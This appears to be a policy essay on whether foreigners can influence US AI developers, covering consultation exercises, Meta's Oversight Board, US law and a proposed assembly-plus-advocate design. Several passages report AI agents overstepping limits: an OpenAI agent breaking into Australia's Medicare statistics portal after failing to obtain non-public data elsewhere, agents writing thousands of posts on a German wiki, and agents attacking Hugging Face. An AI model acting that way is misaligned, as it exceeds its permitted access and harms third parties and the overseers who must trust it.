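5. Staff reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, deferred others and set others aside.

A woman in Nairobi might have qualified if she could read English. But the English requirement excluded most of the world's people, and Americans' share of the participants was about eight times their share of the world's population.

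On average, people agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI took this to mean that they largely agree with the Model Spec, but there are three reasons for caution. If OpenAI compared answers two at a time, a ranker that guessed would agree with people half the time, so the baseline is 50 per cent rather than zero. OpenAI also selected the prompts, and harder ones would have lowered the score. Finally, OpenAI had earlier trained the ranker on data about human preferences so, as it acknowledges, the ranker may agree with people partly because it learned what they like, regardless of the Model Spec.

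An average also hides where people disagree. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, while disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. A question about Kashmir from a student in Lahore, for example, would fall under political content.

The human researcher and the automated system also found somewhat different patterns. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to detect indirect hints of suicide. But a researcher can't read a million explanations, so OpenAI will have to rely more on the automated system if it consults more people.

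### Which changes OpenAI made

OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI already intended but the Model Spec's wording was loose, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. It warned that proposals affecting higher-level rules were less likely to succeed, especially for rules that users and business customers can't override.

The reviewers weighed considerations that participants had not been in a position to judge. They worried that permissive rules could allow manipulation on a huge scale, for example through political messages tailored to each reader. They also noted that participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or whether users might become emotionally dependent. These worries are sensible, because someone ranking four answers to one prompt isn't thinking about the effects of a model giving the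 same answer ten million times. A deliberative poll could have put the worries to participants and asked for their views again, but in this study OpenAI's staff resolved the worries alone.

The reviewers also considered changes that were "already in flight", so OpenAI might have made some of the adopted changes anyway. OpenAI didn't show participants the final wording, so they couldn't say whether it matched what they meant.

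Even so, this study probably had some influence. It generated specific proposals from points of disagreement, where influence is possible, and OpenAI released the data so that others can check which disagreements the company ignored. OpenAI could also have said whether anyone had proposed each adopted change before the study.

The study hasn't given outsiders a formal role in revising the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final version. It mentions collective alignment as one way of collecting feedback, which puts the process at L1 on the Democracy Levels scale.

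### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic tried collective drafting in October 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that works on public input into technology. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a written set of principles. At the time, a model judged possible answers against these principles, and Anthropic used the judgements as training data.

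Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements that had wide support across the groups into a public constitution, about half of which overlapped with the company's own. It then trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models. Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased in some areas.

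This exercise has the clearest claim to have changed a frontier model. When Anthropic compared the public constitution with its own, it found that the public's put more weight on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic said at the release of Claude 3 in March 2024 that it had added a disability rights principle from this research. It might have added the principle eventually without the exercise, but probably not then. The participants, about 1,000 people who were all American, therefore changed one default in a commercial product.

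The method would be less useful to non-Americans on subjects where they disagree with each other. Anthropic left out statements that split the groups, such as those on whether the common good matters more than individual liberty. If people in Lahore and Delhi drafted rules together, they might agree that a chatbot should be polite and admit when it is unsure. But the method would exclude their conflicting statements on Kashmir, and the company would have to decide for itself how the chatbot handles that subject by default.

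Anthropic hasn't repeated the exercise for its main constitution. Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote the January 2026 version with help from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public.

In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. The interviews took place within a week, in 159 countries and 70 languages, and covered the world much better than any citizens' assembly has. But they were closer to market research than to a way of influencing rules, because people who want to influence a rule need to know which one is open to change. They also missed everyone who doesn't use Claude, including people who lost work to it.

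### Global Dialogues

CIP has since run its own series of surveys, called Global Dialogues. In each round, roughly a thousand people around the world answer questions about AI and can react to one another's written answers. Global Dialogues is therefore mainly a preference survey, with a little of the openness of collective drafting.

The sixth round dealt with agents. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) says in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* that labs alone shouldn't decide how these systems develop. CIP passed the findings to Stanford's industry-wide forum, which it was also advising. This gave people in countries that the forum left out an indirect way to reach the six companies, though none had promised to respond.

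CIP is freer than a developer to ask whether companies should build a system at all, because it has no product to delay. But it is further from the decision. Meta pays for its own deliberations and can change a setting that participants dislike, while CIP has to persuade someone at Meta to care about its participants' objections.

### Was a pause ever on the table?

Almost all of the questions that developers asked concerned defaults:

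| Exercise | What people could comment on | Change the company credits to it | Likely influence by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, metaverse, 2022 | Protection from bullying on a platform | Mute assist | Perhaps a little, on one feature |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Principles for a chatbot | A principle on disability rights | None, because all participants were American |
| Meta, chatbots, 2023 | Defaults and personal data | None on its overview page | Unknown, probably small |
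| Meta, agents, 2024 | Defaults and personal data | None on its overview page | Unknown, probably small |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Answers to selected prompts | Some changes to the Model Spec | Some, shared with Americans |
| Six companies, 2025 | Defaults and suitable tasks for agents | None on Meta's page about the forum | Unknown, probably small |
| Meta, wearables, 2025 | Settings, and who should make rules for glasses | None on its overview page | Unknown, probably small |

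None of the guiding questions were about whether a company should train a more capable model, pause, or hold back a release. The industry-wide forum came closest when it asked which tasks people would trust to agents, since a firm "no" on medical tasks could have delayed a medical product. Meta asked what personal data people would give up for better services, but not what the company should give to people who lose their jobs.

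Developers can defend this choice. Ordinary people know how they want a chatbot to speak to them but know little about training runs. After the wearables forum, only 13 per cent of the American participants could say what kind of data companies use to train language models, barely more than before. Describing an unreleased model to 1,500 strangers would also reveal it to the company's competitors.

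People can consider many release decisions without access to secrets or technical knowledge. A developer could ask them whether customer-service agents should get six months' warning before the release of a system that could replace them. The trade-off can be explained in a page. Workers would have time to look for other jobs, but customers would wait longer for a cheaper service. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs and affect more than a single product. This question meets all three conditions, as does the question of when to pause.

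### The case for starting small

Developers present these exercises as first steps. OpenAI calls its study "an early-stage experiment" and says that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert advice. Mistakes about a chatbot's tone are less dangerous than mistakes about its ability to help someone build a weapon. When Meta released the results of its 2023 forum, Broxmeyer (2024) argued in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that publishing them would let other companies, researchers and governments benefit too.

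Since 2022, companies have learned that thousands of people in 32 countries can discuss a product online with software as the moderator. Participants mostly enjoy these discussions, and 87 per cent of the Americans in the wearables forum rated the event as valuable.

If these exercises were first steps, one would expect later ones to be bigger, but Meta's forums shrank from 6,488 people in 32 countries to 1,545 in four and 887 in five. Meta said in 2024 that it wanted to hear more from the Global South, yet its two forums in 2025 had 1,053 participants in total, from the United States and India, the only Global South country left. Landemore, who advised OpenAI's grant programme in 2023, says the programme never came close to what the company's reach could support. No developer has agreed that participants' recommendations will take effect unless it vetoes them, which would move its exercises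 from L1 to L2.

More companies have taken part, and AI agents are a topic closer to frontier AI development than harassment in virtual worlds. A small forum can have more influence than a large one if someone has promised to act on its results, but these companies made no such promise. The case for starting small therefore depends on growth that had not happened by late 2026.

### Participation washing

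Critics call a consultation "participation washing" if it makes an organisation look democratic while leaving its decisions as they were. The sociologist Mona Sloane used the term in 2020, in *Participation-washing could be the next dangerous fad in machine learning*. Applied to these forums, the argument is roughly:

1. The company decides what people may discuss.
2. They discuss matters on which it can easily give way.
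3. It decides what to do with the results.
4. It then says that the public is helping to shape AI.
5. So outsiders and regulators believe that the public has more influence than it does.

The record supports the first four claims fairly well. Fishkin called the industry-wide forum "a pivotal moment in AI development", yet neither Stanford's announcement nor Meta's page on it names a decision that the forum changed. OpenAI openly lists "increasing legitimacy behind how we shape how models behave" as a key goal. A company that gives people real influence deserves some legitimacy in return, so this goal isn't sinister in itself.

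The forums also seem to make people like AI more. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that the share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose during the forums in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025. The increases ranged from 1 point in South Africa to nearly 12 in Turkey. In the US, the share rose from 38 to 47 per cent in 2025. This could be the effect of learning about a useful technology, and Stanford used outside experts and a balanced briefing. But a company that pays for a forum benefits when its customers come to view AI more favourably, even if it ignores every recommendation. One in five Americans at the wearables forum agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

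The last claim is the weakest. The forums got little public attention, so few people can have overestimated them. It is hard to find a regulator who held back because of a forum, such as the one in which Meta consulted 336 Brazilians. The risk will grow if a company starts citing its forums to argue against a law, especially in a country whose citizens took part.

Some of the evidence also counts against the charge. Washing would be easier without control groups, outside academics or a public dataset. Meta let Stanford publish the finding that few Americans want companies to make the rules for using AI glasses in public. A company interested only in praise could have left out the question. Anthropic also changed its constitution. The gap between what was claimed and what changed is wider for the industry-wide forum than for Anthropic's exercise.

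### A consultation with a billion people

Landemore wants developers to go much further. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta have about as many. She proposes that these companies use their models to ask people everywhere what they want from AI, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models would combine the answers into a draft global constitution for AI. People would then improve the draft in live online discussions, and later in national assemblies and a final global assembly, with referendums where possible.

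Her questions are much better than the ones developers have asked so far. People can answer "What should it never be allowed to do?" by saying that companies should stop training more powerful models, and "Who should govern it?" by saying that the companies shouldn't.

She also sees the main dangers. The models that summarise the answers have values of their own. She cites *The Economist*, which compared 25 models with surveys in 88 countries and found that the models often give more extreme answers than the average person. She would have several models check each other, report results by region, and bring in people to correct the models. The users of three American chatbots also don't represent the world's population. OpenAI, Google and Meta don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, and poor people without a phone or a reliable connection would be missing almost everywhere.

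The constitution would not be binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments face consequences for violating. She hopes that companies and states that refused to take part would lose access to joint research or chip deals. Governments and other companies would have to impose these penalties, and the ones with the most chips to withhold are mostly American.

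Consulting far more people could still make a difference. Meta can ignore 336 Brazilians without anyone noticing, but if 50 million told it that agents should not replace workers without warning, and it had to publish their answer, Brazilian politicians and Meta's advertisers would notice. A company that foresaw this might decide not to ask, and the plan does not require it to.

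## Could any of these mechanisms bind a US project? The argument premise by premise

Someone can accept that these mechanisms give outsiders a voice and still doubt that any of them could make a US project do something it would rather not do. A sceptic might put it like this:

1. Outsiders influence a decision only if they reach it while it is open, know enough to judge it, and are costly to ignore.
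2. A US project controls the timing, the information and the cost.
3. So it can grant outsiders a voice and withhold influence, and what remains is consultative cover.

For instance, a developer that flew the woman from Nairobi to San Francisco for a day would choose the date, decide which test results she could see, and lose nothing if it ignored her.

The conclusion goes a little further than the premises. A project that can withhold influence may decide not to, and an ignored consultation provides cover only if people hear about it, which few did in the case of the 2021 Global Assembly. But the sceptic's argument mainly depends on the project being able to withhold influence, because outsiders can't bind a developer if they have influence only when it chooses to allow it.

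### Persuasion without a threat

The claim that outsiders can influence a project only if ignoring them has consequences looks too strong, because people also change their minds when they hear a good reason. A Kenyan engineer who spots a flaw in a safety test can't punish the developer, but she may still get a release postponed. Anthropic added a disability principle to its constitution, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec after a survey, without any threat from the participants.

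Those changes were cheap, and both companies wanted a chatbot that people would like. Persuasion works best when both sides want the same thing and one knows something the other doesn't. It is much less reliable when the developer would have to give up six months of sales.

The Norwegian political theorist Jon Elster uses the phrase "the civilising force of hypocrisy" to describe how arguing in public can constrain even selfish people. He compared the convention that wrote the US Constitution behind closed doors in 1787 with the French assembly that began work on a constitution in 1789 in front of a noisy public. A speaker with an audience can't easily say that he wants something because it will make him rich, so he appeals to a principle. If the principle suits him too neatly, nobody will believe him, so he may have to ask for less than he wants. Later he has to stand by the principle when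 it works against him, or he will look like a fraud.

OpenAI's behaviour in September 2026 may be an example. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode publicly and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Within a week it told the Australian government about a break-in that its security team had recorded by August 12. OpenAI had just promised openness, so it would have looked terrible if somebody else had found the break-in first. But it was already reviewing old incidents and might have written to Australia that week anyway.

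The sceptic can reply that looking terrible harms the project, so the case fits the claim that ignoring outsiders must be harmful to it. But this reply undermines the sceptic's other premise, that the project controls that harm, because the project can't stop newspapers from printing a story or researchers from reading a wiki's edit history.

Elster's mechanism also needs an audience that remembers the promise, and a promise specific enough that people can tell when it has been broken. A promise to "listen to the Global South" is too vague for anyone to catch a developer breaking it, but a promise to tell people within 72 hours that an agent has entered their computers is much easier to check.

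### Facebook's votes

A company that controls a decision can choose to give away some of that control. Facebook offered its users far more formal power than any AI developer has since.

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use, and users protested that the new terms gave it permanent rights over their photos. The company restored the old terms within days, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, promised users a say over future changes. If a proposal drew more than 7,000 comments, users would vote on it, and the result would bind the company if more than 30 per cent of active users took part. By 2012 about four in five users lived outside the United States and Canada, and their votes counted the same as those of American users.

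| Vote | Question | Votes cast | Result | Votes needed to bind | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | Adopt new terms? | About 666,000 | 74% in favour | About 60 million | Adopted them |
| June 2012 | Adopt new terms and a new data policy? | About 343,000 | 87% against | About 270 million | Adopted them |
| December 2012 | Adopt new policies that end the votes? | About 669,000 | 88% against | About 300 million | Ended the votes |

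In December 2012, Facebook users voted by more than seven to one to keep their right to vote. The result would have bound the company only if about as many people as lived in the United States had voted within a week, roughly 450 times the actual turnout. Facebook treated the result as advice, rejected it, and ended user voting.

Facebook could fairly argue that people who vote on terms of use are unusual, and that 0.07 per cent of users shouldn't necessarily decide for the rest. But Facebook had chosen the threshold, and it had known since 2009 that turnout might be about 0.3 per cent. It could have lowered the threshold, or let 1,000 users drawn by lot decide.

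Elster's trap didn't bind Facebook, because the company used the threshold to escape it while keeping to the letter of its promise. Users had done better in February 2009, when they had no vote but created enough bad publicity to make the company back down.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook's owner, now called Meta, later created a stronger mechanism, the Oversight Board, whose members come from many countries. The board issued its first decisions in January 2021. Meta must carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. Meta doesn't have to follow the board's policy advice, but it must respond within 60 days.

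A Cambodian case shows the difference. In January 2023 Hun Sen, then prime minister, threatened opponents with violence in a video on his Facebook page. Meta left it up because it considered the speech newsworthy. In June the board overruled Meta and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend him. With a national election due in July, a suspension would probably have mattered more to his opponents than the removal of a speech from January.

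Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust it can't revoke. It put in $130 million in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. The trustees, whom Meta first selected, may remove members for misconduct but not for their rulings. These arrangements protect the board from retaliation over a single unwelcome ruling, but the money will run out eventually and Meta can decline to provide more. Meta can also change its policies without asking the board. In January 2025 it ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

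Meta's Oversight Board is a counterexample to the claim that a company never gives up control over a decision. But the board rules on individual posts, each worth almost nothing to Meta, while a delay to a new model could cost a developer billions. A developer could let an outside panel overrule its chatbot's refusals at little cost, but it would have a much stronger motive to escape from a panel that could postpone a release.

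### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Outsiders can sometimes put pressure on a company without waiting for it to bind itself. In 2026, Australia tried to impose consequences on OpenAI after an agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for public health insurance.

The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models and was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, based on documents the government released in November, it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. Early on June 19, Australian time, it broke into the Medicare statistics portal instead. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

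OpenAI emailed Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public on September 10, 83 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after its own security team had recorded it. Staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on September 15 and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on September 19.

The Australian public learned of the breach even later, on September 23, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it while in New York for the UN General Assembly. On September 18, a Services Australia official had written that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese had expressed "extreme concern" to Sam Altman.

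Until then the episode had gone almost exactly as the sceptic would expect. OpenAI decided when to tell Australia and supplied most of the facts. It also faced little legal risk. Federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news story.

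### What the hearing obtained

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney on October 6. Altman declined to appear, and the committee had no practical way to make him come from California. He sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. Kwon said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, check training more closely and review its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

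The committee also obtained useful admissions. Kwon agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email, and said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts first. He said OpenAI spends a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power on improving alignment. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a law requiring them to report incidents.

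That last statement could trap OpenAI in the way Elster describes. If the company lobbies against the reporting law next year, any senator can read Kwon's words back to him. But OpenAI could support "mandatory reporting" and still fight over deadlines, penalties and the definition of an incident.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh thought the committee had been too gentle. Its deputy chair later demanded to know why Walsh hadn't supplied the tough questions himself (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Walsh could hardly have written the best ones without the agent's logs, which OpenAI held.

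Americans have had the same difficulty. Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for logs of several incidents the company had disclosed in July, and his office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had failed to release them. A member of Congress who relies on a letter may learn little more than a foreign parliament does.

### What has followed

On November 10 Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review by government agencies, but he didn't publish the review. He announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties", mandatory reporting of breaches, and independent evaluation of models. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

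The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. Under one, the government would "consider" time-bound reporting of misaligned behaviour and incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Under another, officials would explore a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Albanese didn't answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had broken no law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

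The committee's final report added 46 non-binding recommendations. One would give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that developers that train models abroad could satisfy the rules through the network of national AI safety institutes. The committee would also stop regulators from using a company's compulsory incident reports to penalise it, though regulators could still investigate independently. This would make it less risky for the company to report honestly, which may matter more than a large fine if nobody else can detect a breach.

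By the counterfactual test, Australia has probably had a modest influence on OpenAI so far. OpenAI had started reviewing past incidents after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a US company, and has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents, so it would probably have promised faster notification even without the hearing in Sydney. The hearing did put OpenAI's explanation and its support for a reporting law on the public record. Such a law could achieve more by replacing OpenAI's discretion with a deadline and a penalty, but there is no bill yet.

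The breach also helped because it was easy to understand. An American company's agent had entered a trusted public service without permission, and no Australian politician would lose votes by objecting. The woman in Nairobi suffered a larger loss from an agent that worked as its developer intended, and her government has less to bargain with.

### What US law allows

A promise to foreigners would be hardest to make binding if the US government ran the project itself. The Constitution's Appointments Clause allows only the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers, and senior ones need the Senate's approval. The Supreme Court treats people as officers if they hold a continuing post and exercise significant authority under federal law. An assembly chosen by lot therefore almost certainly couldn't have the legal power to halt a federal training run. The president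 could appoint its members one by one, but could probably dismiss them too.

US courts also limit how far the government can hand its decisions to others. In 2025 the Supreme Court let a private company help calculate the charges that fund telephone subsidies because a federal agency kept the final say. Handing decisions to international bodies raises similar doubts. An environmental group argued that the US government had violated decisions that countries made under a treaty on the ozone layer. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that those decisions weren't binding law in American courts, partly because Congress might not be able to give an international body that kind of lawmaking power.

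Secrecy is another obstacle. Presidential orders generally reserve security clearances for US citizens and give foreigners only limited access in rare cases. The government can share secrets with allied governments by agreement, but an assembly with members from 60 countries would see almost none of what it was judging.

These rules still allow advice. A statute could require a federal project to consider an assembly's recommendations and publish its reasons for rejecting them, as long as an American official decides.

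The United States has sometimes gone further when another country had enough to offer. In 1987 Canada walked out of trade talks because it wanted protection from US duties on its exports. The compromise let panels of American and Canadian experts review those duties and send any decision that broke US law back to the US agency. The panels' rulings bind the two governments, and a later agreement with Canada and Mexico keeps the system. American companies have argued that the system violates the Appointments Clause, but no court has settled the question. The panels resemble a powerful ombudsperson, because they apply American rules and can't write new ones.

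The atomic bomb is a more dramatic precedent. Britain had scientists and early research to contribute, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. This gave a foreign government a veto, at least on paper, over the most secret project in the United States. Britain consented in July 1945 without trying to change the plan, so the veto didn't alter the decision. Leading senators learned of the agreement only in 1947 and were appalled, and Britain gave up the veto the next year.

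A private company has more freedom because the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to it. It could sign a contract that lets a foreign body delay a release and makes the company pay if it refuses to wait. A trust whose members own no shares in Anthropic already has the power to choose a majority of the company's directors. A developer could give a similar role to people from abroad.

Such arrangements have limits too. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can change the trust's powers without its consent. Export rules may prevent a developer from showing foreigners technical details of an unreleased model, even inside the United States. Congress could also outlaw such arrangements entirely.

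### A combined design

An assembly, a cleared advocate and a group of allied governments might achieve together what none of them could alone. Suppose Australia, Britain, Japan and the European Union agree on the following plan:

1. Each year a global assembly of 400 people ranks its demands on frontier developers.
2. The governments make its top two demands conditions for selling AI services in their markets, unless they publish reasons for refusing.
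3. A security-cleared advocate inspects each developer's records and announces whether it has met the conditions.

In its first year, the assembly demands that developers tell, within 72 hours, anyone whose computers an agent has entered. It also wants six months' warning before the release of any agent that does customer-service work.

The assembly adds a list of demands that neither the companies nor the governments wrote, and people from Kenya have a chance of a seat in the assembly that writes it. The advocate gives people outside the developer a way to learn of a break-in, since a 72-hour rule is of little use if only the developer knows that one happened. The governments add consequences for ignoring the demands.

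How large a loss they must be able to impose depends on what they demand. Suppose a developer earns 50 billion dollars a year, 30 per cent of it (15 billion) from the four markets, and that waiting six months to release its new agent would cost it 6 billion. If refusing to wait could lose it those markets for a year, it should wait if it thought the chance of a ban was above 6/15, or 40 per cent. Australia alone might account for 1 billion, so even if a ban there were certain, the developer would lose less by leaving Australia than by waiting.

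Reporting break-ins is much cheaper. If it cost 50 million dollars a year, Australia alone could make the developer comply as long as the chance of a ban was above 5 per cent. This may be part of why OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed a reporting law so readily. Middle-sized countries can probably get cheap changes on their own but need partners for expensive ones.

### Where the design could fail

The assembly could ask for something too vague to enforce, as the 2021 assembly did. It would also have to set its priorities without knowing about unreleased models, so it might spend a year discussing customer service while a developer prepared something far more dangerous. An emergency session could help, but only if somebody who knew about the danger was free to call one.

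A developer could keep the worst logs from the advocate, so she would need the right to search its systems herself and to interview staff in private. Her public answer would have to be a clear yes or no, unlike the Data Protection Review Court's standard reply. In a federal project, American officials would decide whether to give her a security clearance and could classify her answer.

The governments are the most likely point of failure, because a ban would hurt their own people. An Australian hospital that relied on the developer's model, for example, would lose access to it. The Australian committee heard evidence that foreign export controls and suppliers' decisions can cut off access to advanced AI, even from a close ally. Washington could also threaten tariffs on any country that enforced a ban, and a developer that expected the coalition to split would ignore the threat of a ban.

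Some of the governments also lack the necessary laws. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to inspect models and the lack of a "power to stop". The committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Britain's AI Security Institute currently depends on developers' voluntary cooperation.

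A market ban would do little to a federal project that sells nothing. Allied governments would instead have to withhold something the project needs, such as sites for data centres, chipmaking equipment or intelligence. Most would hesitate to risk their military alliance with the United States over an assembly's demand.

### Whose influence would it be?

If the design worked, allied governments would do most of the binding and would prefer some of the assembly's demands to others. The Australian government accepted a recommendation to consider time-bound reporting before any global assembly had asked for it. If the chance that the coalition would insist on 72-hour reporting were 80 per cent without the assembly and 85 per cent with it, the assembly would add only 5 percentage points.

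Six months' warning for customer-service workers is different, because voters in Japan or Germany may like cheap service and have no particular reason to protect jobs in Kenya. The chance that the governments would insist on a warning might be 2 per cent without the assembly and 10 per cent with it. The assembly's influence would then be 8 percentage points, but the demand would still have a 90 per cent chance of failing.

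These figures are guesses, but the pattern seems likely. The coalition would press hardest for what its members already wanted, and the assembly would make those demands look like the wishes of humanity. The assembly would then give political cover to the allied governments as well as to the developer.

Governments can also filter advice before the public sees it. In October 2026, critics accused the Australian government of vetting a letter from the parliament's AI inquiry, and one senator worried about interference (The Queenslander, *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted*, 2026). An assembly of foreigners would have fewer defenders than a parliamentary committee.

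The best protection against this is the rule that governments must act on the assembly's top two demands or publish their reasons for refusing. It would give the assembly some power over its sponsors, especially if they signed up before they knew what it would demand. If it then ranked the Kenyan workers' demand first, they would be in an awkward position. A government that published a weak reason for refusing would be caught in Elster's trap, and its opposition could use that reason against it.

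Even so, the woman in Nairobi would depend on ministers in Canberra and Tokyo who don't need her vote. She would have two sets of decision-makers she can't remove instead of one, although the second would at least have promised to give reasons. Kenya could join the coalition and gain a share of the decision, but its ministers might also have other priorities.

### Would American voters lose control?

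Suppose Congress decides, after an election fought partly on the subject, that developers should be free to release customer-service agents as soon as the agents are ready. The allied governments then demand six months' warning, and a developer that wants a single worldwide release date delays the release everywhere. A baker in Ohio who hoped to use the agent for her orders has to wait because of a demand from governments she can't vote out.

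Defenders of the design can answer that the condition covers only sales in the allied countries. The developer could release the agent in Ohio on time and delay it in those countries. Choosing a single release date would be a business decision, like the ones American companies already make when they adapt products to foreign rules. Governments that set conditions for their own markets are also answering to their own voters.

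They can add that American voters currently have little control to lose, because company executives make most of the decisions. Pressure on a company takes power mainly from those executives. An advocate's public report might also help Americans, since Representative Casar could read it. This answer is good while Congress hasn't addressed the question, but it is much weaker in the example, where Congress has considered it and voters have had their say.

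Voters have the strongest complaint when the project belongs to the government. If they elect a president who promised to train a powerful model quickly, and threats from allies force him to slow down, foreigners have partly overridden an election. Cosmopolitans would still deny that Americans were entitled to decide alone. Their opponents could accept allies bargaining with each other, as governments always have, but not an American official letting a foreign assembly decide for him.

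It would help if the United States accepted any such limit openly. Roosevelt gave Britain its veto in secret, so voters could neither approve the promise nor object to it. Congress approved the trade panels with Canada by statute and can repeal that statute if Americans change their minds. But a law that voters can repeal gives outsiders power only as long as those voters accept it, unless repealing it would also make Americans lose something they want to keep.
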